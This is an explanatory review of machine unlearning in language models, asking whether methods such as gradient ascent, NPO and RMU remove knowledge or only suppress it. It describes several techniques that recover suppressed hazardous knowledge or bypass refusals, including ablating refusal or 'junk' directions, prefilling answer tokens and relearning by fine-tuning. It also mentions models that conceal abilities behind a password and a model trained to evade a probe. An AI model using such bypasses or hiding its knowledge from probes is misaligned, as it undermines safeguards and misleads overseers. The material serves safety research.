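# Suppression versus genuine removal of knowledge in unlearned language models

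## What unlearning does to a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model, such as a person's private details or instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen, usually without retraining it from scratch. It grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers began asking what such a demand could mean for a model already trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim widened once models began to generate text and images. Unlearning now covers both removing the effect of particular training data from a model and keeping particular content out of its outputs. A method can keep content out of the outputs while most of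 that content's effect on the model remains, and someone who reads only the outputs may be unable to tell.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, which builds a chatbot's answer one token at a time.

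A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple connected units, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, and the final output layer turns the result into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal representations, or activations. They change with each input and exist only while the model processes it, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

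Training sets the model's weights. The training algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent) and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Developers do this first on a very large general collection (pre-training) and then on smaller, selected data (fine-tuning). Most of the money goes to pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a projection that the computing costs of pre-training would exceed $1 billion for some models by 2027.

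Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find a specific piece of information among a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. In this literature, "knowledge" is shorthand for whatever in the weights lets the model produce the right answer.

### The birth-year example

Suppose only one document in the training data mentions that Marta Ellinwood, an invented person, was born in 1957. After training, an examiner asks the model to choose her birth year from 1951, 1957, 1962 and 1968. The model gives 1957 a probability of 0.94.

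Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a similar test from randomly generated names and birth years so that nobody could guess the facts. General knowledge rules out that the World Health Organization began a million years ago, but it does not help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949. Even invented facts can easily be guessable, though. For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up author biographies, and in a first draft most of the birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, with a very high concentration in 1975. A model with no information about an author could have done well by answering 1975 every time. For the final version, which has 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, they set the birth year and several other attributes in advance.

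Unlearning starts from the original model, which was trained on all the data. The forget set holds the training examples that the developer wants the model to unlearn, here the single document about Ellinwood. The retain set holds the data whose effect should stay. Applying an unlearning method to the original model produces the unlearned model. Where possible, researchers compare it with a retrained reference, a model trained the same way but without the forget set. The retrained reference has no information about Ellinwood, and over many people like her it would pick the right year about a quarter of the time. When a request is broader than one document, the examples in the forget set only represent what should be removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues for giving the two kinds of task different names.

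The retrained reference would be the solution as well as the yardstick if retraining were practical. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) names as obstacles both the expense and the labour of finding everything to leave out, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. *TOFU* avoids both by fine-tuning an existing model on the 200 invented authors. Repeating that short fine-tuning without 2, 10 or 20 of them takes little compute.

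### The common methods

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights to raise the loss there. On Ellinwood's question the loss starts at 0.06, the negative logarithm of 0.94. A model choosing blindly among four years has a loss of 1.39. Gradient ascent raises the loss to 1.39 and then past it, because the loss has no upper limit and nothing in the procedure detects when the model is only guessing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model may briefly come closer to the retrained reference but then collapses, with its performance on other tasks dropping to zero and its outputs turning into gibberish.

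Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low, so that the algorithm minimises

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets and α, the retain coefficient in Deeb and Roger's version, sets how much the retain set counts. With α at zero the method is plain gradient ascent. A larger α protects the rest of the model, at the price of weaker unlearning.

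Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, slows the ascent. It adapts a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Each step points in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but NPO scales it by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the probability of the unwanted answer falls below what the original model gave it. Once 1957 has become improbable enough, the Ellinwood document hardly changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On the *TOFU* data, they got reasonable results when unlearning half of the authors, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

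*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU fine-tunes the model so that, on text from the forget set, the activations at a chosen layer move towards a vector of set length in one fixed, random direction, while on text from the retain set they stay close to those of the original model. In practice, changing the weights of three layers is enough. The later layers then receive activations that they cannot process properly. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that steering the activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions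 fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, for example in *DETER* (2026).

Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and fine-tuned the model on these pairs together with the retain set. The loss has no term for the correct answer, which becomes less probable only because another reply has taken its place. The method therefore closely resembles refusal training, where developers train a model to decline certain requests without trying to remove what it knows.

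Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods counts as removal. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify them by their designers' intent, with gradient ascent and NPO as removal, and RMU and "I don't know" training as suppression. They concede that there is no theoretical guarantee or direct evidence that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a language model. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because both act on how likely the model is to produce certain outputs. This classification better fits how the methods work. The loss in gradient ascent depends only on the probability of an output, so any change of weights that lowers this probability satisfies it, whether or not the information is removed.

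### Why a wrong answer settles little

Suppression means that the unlearned model no longer expresses the knowledge but still holds it in some recoverable form. Removal means that the model no longer holds the knowledge, though what counts as holding it depends on the chosen criterion. Most evaluations test only the model's answers. The made-up probabilities below show how little an answer can reveal.

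| Model | 1951 | 1957 | 1962 | 1968 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1957 |
| Retrained reference | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1962 |
| Unlearned model A | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1962 |
| Unlearned model B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1962 |

Three of the four models answer 1962, but only the retrained reference lacks the information. Model A gives 1957 almost the same probability as 1962, and far more than the other years. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting" when a model starts to answer wrongly while the true answer keeps its old probability. Model B avoids 1957 so consistently that an examiner could infer that it is the birth year. If tested on a thousand people like Ellinwood, a model like B would score 0%, while one that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. A benchmark that rewards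 the lowest score would therefore rank model B above the retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection to output-based measures in general, because refusing every question can push a model's score towards zero even though it behaves quite unlike the retrained one. A correct answer to a single question also proves little, since a blind guess is right one time in four.

Looking at the probabilities exposes both A and B, but it would not expose every case, because the probabilities depend on how the question is asked. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment that asked a model for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. Unlearning had strongly suppressed the model's normal answer. But when the experimenters supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the point where the name should come, the model gave the right name with high accuracy (a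 leakage score of 0.9). Unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording that leads up to the name, so anyone who had asked only the plain question would have wrongly concluded that the name was gone.

There may also be a middle ground between full suppression and full removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level at which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it.

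### Where the year could still be

After the model stops answering 1957, the year is most exposed in the output layer, where anyone who can see the probabilities can find it. It may still be the second most likely answer, with a high probability, as in model A, or it may leave a conspicuous gap in the probabilities, as in model B.

The knowledge may also survive in the activations. The middle layers could still compute a representation of 1957 whenever Ellinwood's name comes up, while the last few layers fail to pass it on. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) cites earlier studies that decoded supposedly erased knowledge from the intermediate layers of unlearned models.

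The weights can hold more information than the activations show, because each input draws on only part of what they store. Deeb and Roger cite RMU as an example. Probes, which are small models that read information out of another model's activations, do not reach high accuracy on RMU models. Yet jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still extract the hazardous information. In the Ellinwood example, 1957 would be absent from the activations while the model processes the plain question, but would return with a different prompt or after a little more fine-tuning.

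Finally, the model may be able to infer the year from other documents. If the training data also contained a chess club's newsletter reporting that Ellinwood turned forty in 1997, even the retrained reference could arrive at 1957, and deleting the original document would have achieved little. The example assumes that no such document exists, but real requests seldom allow that assumption. Liu notes that a fact such as who is president of the United States is scattered across news articles, books and casual messages. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book, where the person asking does not know which passages, quotations or near-copies in the training data support it. They assembled forget sets by searching for related text, but the effects of unlearning these sets varied widely across models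 and unlearning methods, and the target was not selectively suppressed.

Researchers have used four criteria to decide whether knowledge such as Ellinwood's birth year is really gone. The first, indistinguishability, requires that no test can tell the unlearned model from one trained without the forget set. The second, which sounds stricter, requires that the weights carry no information about the year, so that apart from chance they would be the same if the document had said 1958. The third, a more practical criterion, counts the year as gone if an attacker who fine-tunes or otherwise manipulates the model needs at least as much effort to recover it as they would with a model that never had it. The fourth requires that nobody can read the year out of the activations at any layer.

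## Output suppression and its resemblance to refusal training

### Networks small enough to read

Nobody can inspect a large language model's weights and tell whether they still store a particular fact, such as Ellinwood's birth year. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies networks with only two layers, where a person can see what the weights store. The researchers trained each network to recognise a handful of clauses, each standing for one piece of knowledge. A clause is a set of on/off inputs, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 out of sixteen, and the network should answer yes whenever every input in at least one clause is on. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. "Positive" neurons have large weights on the inputs of a clause, while "negative" neurons push the answer back towards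 no when stray inputs are on.

The researchers then made the networks unlearn one or two target clauses, choosing settings that reduced detection of the target to zero but preserved detection of the other clauses. They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to be better at the target, then subtracts that change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data without the target.

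The table gives the cosine distance between the weights for the target clause before and after unlearning, where 0 means they point the same way and 1 means they are unrelated. The last three columns give the median number of fine-tuning rounds, up to a limit of 60, before a network again recognised the target in 80% of cases.

| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Fine-tuned on the target | Fine-tuned on other clauses | Fine-tuned on all clauses |
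| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | never | never |

Judging by answers alone, all three methods worked. The weights show that gradient ascent hardly touched the clause.

Fine-tuning on the target is a weak test of whether knowledge was removed, because it supplies the missing information. Even the distilled network learned the clause that way in 17 rounds. Feng, Xu and colleagues raise the same concern in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* about some tests on language models. Fine-tuning on the other clauses is a better test, because that data doesn't describe the target. It restored the target in 46% of the networks after gradient ascent and in 83% after the task-vector method. When the clauses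 shared some inputs, the figures rose to 83% and 100%.

The distances for distillation are weaker evidence of removal than they seem. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually store the same clause in different neurons, so a new network would probably show a distance of about 1 even if it had learned the target. The target's failure to return is better evidence that distillation removed it.

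Kodama and colleagues also asked how fine-tuning on data about other clauses could revive the target clause. The original edit might have been so small that any disturbance of the weights undid it, or fine-tuning might have reversed the edit. To test this, they measured what share of the length of fine-tuning's change to each clause's weights lay along the line of the original edit. For the target clause, the average share was 0.97 to 1.00 after the task-vector method and 0.85 to 1.00 after gradient ascent. A change in a random direction would average only about 0.3 to 0.4, because each clause had four to eight inputs. The share is the same for movement in either direction along the line, but since the target came back, the weights were presumably moving back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features in the network, so training on some of them restores the arrangement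 that served them all.

### How a small edit hides a fact

A language model computes a score for every token, then converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose an edit subtracts 5 from the score for 1957 in the Ellinwood question. The probability of 1957 falls from 0.94 to about 0.10, and 1962 becomes the most likely answer at 0.45. Everything the model computed before the subtraction is unchanged, and adding the 5 back restores the right answer.

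Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced this effect in a small network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. For each output, the network computes a score, adds a constant (the bias) and reports zero if the sum is negative. They trained the output side to stop reporting one feature. Afterwards, the output ranked inputs with the feature above inputs without it with 50.5% accuracy, no better than chance. In all 100 networks of one type, however, the feature still raised its score, but not enough to make the sum positive. Restoring a single bias to its old value raised the ranking accuracy to 81.5%.

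That experiment kept the input side of the network fixed, so the feature could not have disappeared from the four numbers. When the researchers let the input side change at the same rate, the length of the feature's representation there fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training only the other fifteen outputs could also weaken the feature, because the feature interfered with them. More flexible predictors still found traces of it. Continued training can therefore bring suppression closer to removal if it changes the weights that form the representation.

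Unlearning often takes effect mainly in a language model's later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning, and found that they were almost identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. It concludes that the model's encoding of the sensitive knowledge stays largely intact.

An edit that applied to every prompt would ruin the model, so some weights have to respond to the topic and others have to change the processing that follows. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found this arrangement in a version of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU. On hazardous prompts, its activations differed sharply from the original model's from the eighth layer onwards, because the unlearned model was adding a large vector that they call "junk". They estimated the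 vector's direction by subtracting the original model's average activations from the unlearned model's, then removed the component along that direction from every activation. The output, which had been mostly blank lines and fragments, became fluent. The model regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

The repair did not recover all of the lost knowledge. When Arditi and Chughtai asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug, the original model named one, the unlearned model printed blank lines, and the repaired model replied in good English that no such mutation was known. They suspect that RMU makes neurons that used to contribute the knowledge produce junk instead, so blocking the junk does not restore what those neurons contributed. Their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive.

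### Refusal as a switch on top of the knowledge

The method that Arditi and Chughtai used to clear the junk came from research on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference. With *r* as the direction of that difference, scaled to length one, they replaced every activation *x* with

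x′ = x − (r · x) r

so that nothing in the model could point along *r*. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then largely stopped refusing. Adding the difference to the activations had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The harmful knowledge had been there all along, behind something close to a switch.

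Later work found that refusal has a more complex mechanism than the 2024 account described. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes research that found families of directions that can each control refusal, as well as a separate direction for whether a request is harmful. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. None of these findings casts doubt on the claim that the model still has the knowledge when it refuses.

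Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, test refusal and unlearning the same way. They run a fine-tuned model and its predecessor on the same prompt, replace the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the predecessor's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. Refusal of harmful requests fell almost to zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and by about half in three other models. The layer at which half of the drop in refusal had occurred ranged from 31% to 88% of the way through the model. The same swap also extracted unlearned knowledge.

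The unlearning result is weaker evidence than the refusal result. Both models in the refusal experiment have the harmful knowledge, so the swap isolates the refusal. In the unlearning experiment, the predecessor is the original model, which still has the knowledge, so the activations taken from it may already contain the answer. The result shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still express the knowledge, but not that the model could have produced the answer alone.

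Some unlearning methods deliberately train the model to refuse. The method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), known as LUNAR, starts from prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist. As *TULIP* (2026) describes it, LUNAR takes the difference between the average activations on those prompts and on the forget set, and trains the model to shift its activations on the forget set by a multiple of that difference. Training changes only one set of weights in one layer. LUNAR uses the layer where the model's responses most clearly state that it cannot answer and do not cite danger or ethics as the reason.

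A co-author of the paper that introduced RMU wondered, in a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's post, whether to class the method as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal, although it was not meant as refusal. One of the post's authors replied that refusal acts as an implicit classifier in front of the model, which a jailbreak can fool, whereas unlearning tries to interfere with the ability itself. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and Huang, 2025) questions how much this difference matters in practice, since removing specific directions from the activations recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of models edited with RMU.

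In at least one unlearned model, unlearning and refusal use separate mechanisms. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether unlearning switches on the refusal that a model already has. Of the six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct it examined, only one, made with a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough for the test. Blocking that direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the hazardous biology questions did not improve, and the confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 percentage points. Blocking the direction that unlearning had introduced, as Arditi and Chughtai did, recovered 61% of the lost accuracy in the same model. The version with "I don't know" training had stopped refusing harmful prompts altogether, which is another reason to distinguish unlearning from refusal.

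### The opening words of an answer

Refusal training also leaves much of the response untouched. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers and found that the probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, although it had no refusal training. Starting the chat models' responses with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack's success rate from near zero to over 50%.

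Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training rewards. A model that learns to begin with "I cannot" almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer during training, so it gets little practice at stopping there. Shallow refusal is common but avoidable. Qi and colleagues showed that training on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal makes the effect deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training scheme that suppressed unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and the 100th token.

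Unlearning has a weakness of the same shape. In the Kuwait City example, the original model's answer opens by repeating the question ("The full name of the fictitious author born in...") and only then gives the name. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* separates these template tokens from the keyword tokens that carry the information, and tracks the ratio

L_template / L_keyword

where each L is the average loss on one kind of token. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the model was losing the wording faster than the name. The questions in the forget set nearly all have the same form, and so do the answers, so every example pushes against the same few phrases, while each name occurs in only a few examples. Supplying the template therefore does to an unlearned model what Qi and colleagues did to a chat model when they supplied the start of a harmful answer. Both skip the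 part of the response that training changed most.

This also explains an odd pattern in relearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors did not bring the names back, but fine-tuning on name questions about different authors did so within a few steps. In a second test, the researchers replaced the answers in a biochemistry text that a model had unlearned with nonsense. For example, the "HEXXH motif", a short pattern of amino acids in two enzymes, became a "basilican motif". The altered text could not have taught the model the real answers, yet about 24 steps of fine-tuning on it brought the model almost back to its original performance on questions about the real text.

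The remedy is to vary the wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the losses on template and keyword tokens evened out. Supplying the template then elicited the name in 30% of cases after 25 steps of unlearning, and in none after that. The suppression at least applied to the name itself, though this test still measures only outputs.

### Models that pretend to forget

Suppression can also depend on the prompt. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to reply "forgot" whenever a question concerned a word that the prompt had marked for forgetting. For example, the model should refuse to say where the Eiffel Tower is if the marked word is "Paris", but should answer if it is "Japan". On questions of the kind used in training, Llama 2 13B said "forgot" every time it should have and correctly answered 80% of the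 other questions.

Takashiro and colleagues examined the model's internal processing with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of each earlier layer. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers in both conditions, and "forgot" overtook it only at the last layer. "Paris" also appeared when the marked word was "Japan", so the model cannot simply have copied it from the prompt. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

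Their broader measurements support this less clearly. Takashiro and colleagues also scored how consistently the right answer was the top candidate across layers, and most scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.42 for the two main fine-tuning methods. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the scores were zero or close to it, which they interpret as more aggressive forgetting. But fine-tuning only the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers, including whatever they store about Paris, so a low score must at least sometimes reflect a limit of the logit lens.

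### Where the resemblance ends

When a model refuses, the user learns that it is withholding something and can look elsewhere. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU do not train the model to give any particular response in place of the original answer, so the output may be wrong, irrelevant or garbled. A confident wrong year for Ellinwood misleads the user, whereas "I can't help with that" does not. Garbled text warns the user, but it also shows an attacker which topics the developer targeted. The damage can spread well beyond the forget set. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) searched for such damage and found that up to 98.7% of its test cases drew irrelevant or nonsensical responses, although the original model could answer them.

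Test format also affects refusal-trained and unlearned models differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that a model is less likely to refuse hazardous questions when it has to answer with a letter. A multiple-choice test can therefore bypass refusal without any attack, whereas unlearned models do badly on such tests. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared the written answers of models from eight unlearning methods with the underlying token scores and found that the two generally agreed, so unlearning does not seem to work mainly by disturbing how a model phrases its choice. RMU held up well against the paper's prompt attacks, but adding Hindi filler text to the question raised accuracy to 57.3% for another method, ELM.

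Unlearning also seems harder to reverse than refusal training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared the two on the invented authors. Models trained to say "I don't know", or to prefer a refusal, stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning on similar questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO also recovered, but consistently less.

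An unlearned model may not fully recover when researchers remove the block. Arditi and Chughtai's repaired model regained only part of its lost accuracy, and even that part may overstate how much knowledge it recovered. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the explanations that two repaired models gave for answers that had changed after the repair. Only 40% and 47% of them showed reasoning that supported the correct choice. The others contradicted it, were incoherent or did not support it. Much of the incoherence was already there before the repair, so some of the shortfall is general damage. With RMU, suppression accounts for a large part of the effect but probably not all of it.

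### Concealment and erasure

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, distinguishes suppression from erasure differently and classifies RMU and NPO as erasure. The method is based on a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads its activations at the last token of each option. The "recognition direction" is the average difference in activations between the right option and the decoys, on questions the model is known to answer correctly. For a new question, the option whose activations reach furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

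When a prompt told models to answer falsely, this readout still found the right option 70% to 87% of the time across eight models. On questions the models did not know, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, where chance is 25%. It reached 93% on a model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contained a password. By contrast, unlearning with RMU lowered Gemma 2 9B's recognition of hazardous material from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. Unlearning with NPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's recognition on biology from 85% to 38%. Zephyr-7B retained more after NPO, falling from 91% to 51%.

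In Dingeto's definition, a model *conceals* knowledge if a prompt, a password or some other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. If no such trigger works, the knowledge counts as *erased*. This avoids the circularity of defining erasure by the readout. The distinction is sensible for testing whether a model is underperforming on purpose, but it leaves out a good deal as a criterion for removal.

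This standard does not cover changes to the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. After gradient ascent, most of Kodama and colleagues' networks would meet the standard as long as no input revealed the clause, even though it is still plainly visible in their weights.

It also leaves out edits to the activations. An attacker can block RMU's junk direction while the model runs, which changes no weights but is not a prompt, a password or a trigger. Even for prompts, the result depends on how hard someone has searched for one that works. If jailbreaks extract hazardous information from RMU models, as Deeb and Roger note, then RMU fails the test meant to classify it as erasure.

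The readout cannot show whether the knowledge is gone either, because RMU scrambles the activations on the text that the readout has to interpret. A low score could mean that the knowledge was removed or that the scrambling hides it. Dingeto reports a control score of 75% as evidence that the readout still worked after RMU, but the control rules out this interference only if it covers text on which RMU scrambles the activations. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the readout, and the model's recognition score fell to the level of unknown questions while it kept its abilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used a different kind of probe and found leakage from the internal representations of unlearned models on three benchmarks.

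Comparing RMU with circuit breaking makes the boundary look even less clear. Circuit breaking, a defence that also disrupts a model's internal representations, grew out of RMU, according to the RMU co-author who commented on Arditi and Chughtai's post. Dingeto nevertheless classes it as concealment, because the readout scored 90% on a circuit-broken model and the right prompt could restore the model's abilities. For Zephyr-7B after RMU, the readout fell from 91% to 46% on biology, which Dingeto counts as erasure. But Arditi and Chughtai, working on what appears to be the same released model, recovered 71% of the lost biology accuracy by blocking a single direction for each topic, so at least that much of the knowledge was concealed.

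## What is supposed to be gone: the influence of data, a fact or an ability

Now suppose the training data does hold a second clue to Marta Ellinwood's birth year, a 1991 newspaper report that gives her age as 34. The developer deletes the document that states the year and retrains the model from scratch, but the model still answers 1957, the only one of the four options that fits the report.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the developer set out to remove. The new model never saw the deleted document, so the document's influence is completely gone, but the fact is not. If the developer wanted a model that cannot work out birth years from ages, the target would be an ability, and deleting documents about one woman would not remove it. Papers on unlearning pursue all three targets, often with the same methods and tests, so a claim of removal means little without a stated target.

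### Untraining and unlearning

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a position paper by Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues, proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and keeps "unlearning" for the wider aim. The terms follow an old distinction between training, which lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which lowers its error on the whole population they came from, including cases it was not trained on. Training usually produces learning, but a model can also fit its examples and do badly on the rest of the population.

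A training procedure A produces the model A(D) from training data D, and the forget set S is part of D. Untraining succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from the retrained reference A(D \ S), the model trained on D without S. (Training involves chance, so the comparison is between two distributions of models, with tolerances usually written ε and δ.) For unlearning, let S_full be every example in D that shows the unwanted behaviour or concept. The result has to be indistinguishable from A(D \ S_full), a model trained without any examples of that behaviour or concept, even though the forget set may be only a sample of S_full. An unlearning algorithm therefore has to generalise from the forget set to the rest of S_full.

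The paper illustrates this with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong because few other stars remain to learn from, but it still gets both circles right because the retain set has several more circles. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and still classifies the other shapes correctly. This last result depends on the paper's stated assumption that a model trained without circles and stars would fail on all of them.

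The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every relevant example, as it did while only one document mentioned Ellinwood's birth year. The two aims differ once the newspaper report mentions it too.

### How much one document matters

The memorization score, which Feldman introduced in 2020, measures how far a model depends on one training example to get that same example right:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

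Each probability is the share of models, over many training runs, that answer correctly. Suppose twenty models train on all the data, including the document with the birth year, and nineteen of them choose 1957. Another twenty train without that document. If nothing else mentions Ellinwood, they can only guess, and about five choose 1957. The score is 19/20 − 5/20 = 0.70. If the training data of all forty models also includes the newspaper report, perhaps seventeen of the second twenty choose 1957, and the score drops to 19/20 − 17/20 = 0.10.

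With a score that low, untraining the document perfectly would barely change the model, but unlearning the fact would still take a substantial change. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Untraining one example from such a model requires almost no change, but the model may still contain detailed knowledge of the subject.

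A low score means that an example is replaceable, not that the model learned nothing from it. The newspaper report would also score about 0.10, because the other document supplies the same information, but if both were removed, the models would be guessing again. Examples with high scores tend to be oddities that no other example supports, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair".

The same subtraction can measure how one example affects the model's answers on another, which the paper calls cross-influence. When an example in the forget set has high cross-influence, perfect untraining will make the model worse at things outside that set. This loss is correct, because the retrained reference has it too.

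### One operation, two names

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They want other names for the wider aims, which they consider matters of policy because somebody has to decide what the model should no longer say.

| What should go | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The influence of particular examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
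| A fact or concept, wherever the model learned it | Unlearning | Suppression, editing or obfuscation, depending on the method |
| An ability | Unlearning, if a definite set of examples teaches it; otherwise outside the definition | Capability suppression |

This is mostly a dispute about words. Both papers use the retrained reference as the standard for removing the influence of data, and both accept that a correctly treated model may still answer questions about the forget set. They also agree that the confusion causes harm, and the evidence supports them. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. They also note that gradient ascent and NPO can stop a model from producing a particular sentence while it still produces paraphrases with the same content.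 This may not be a failure if the target was the sentence.

A test for the influence of particular examples can miss knowledge that remains in the model. A membership inference attack estimates whether a given example was in the training data. The attack could fail on every example in the forget set while the model retains knowledge of the subject from training examples outside that set.

Even with a shared vocabulary, researchers would still disagree about how to define what a model should forget. Triantafillou and colleagues think the wider aim has an objective standard, which is the model trained without S_full. Yoon and colleagues deny that the training data determine how far a request to forget extends. Someone who asks a model to forget the novelist Stephen King might mean his biography, his books, quotations from them or the film adaptations. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge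 that a partial forget set does not determine which behaviour it represents, and that nobody may be able to list S_full in practice. The standard is clear enough for invented authors, because the experimenters wrote every document, but for "hazardous biology" someone still has to make a policy decision about what the request covers.

Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour", provided each qualified term has its own guarantee and standard of comparison. This seems the more likely outcome because the broad usage is already firmly established.

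### What the data contained and what the model can work out

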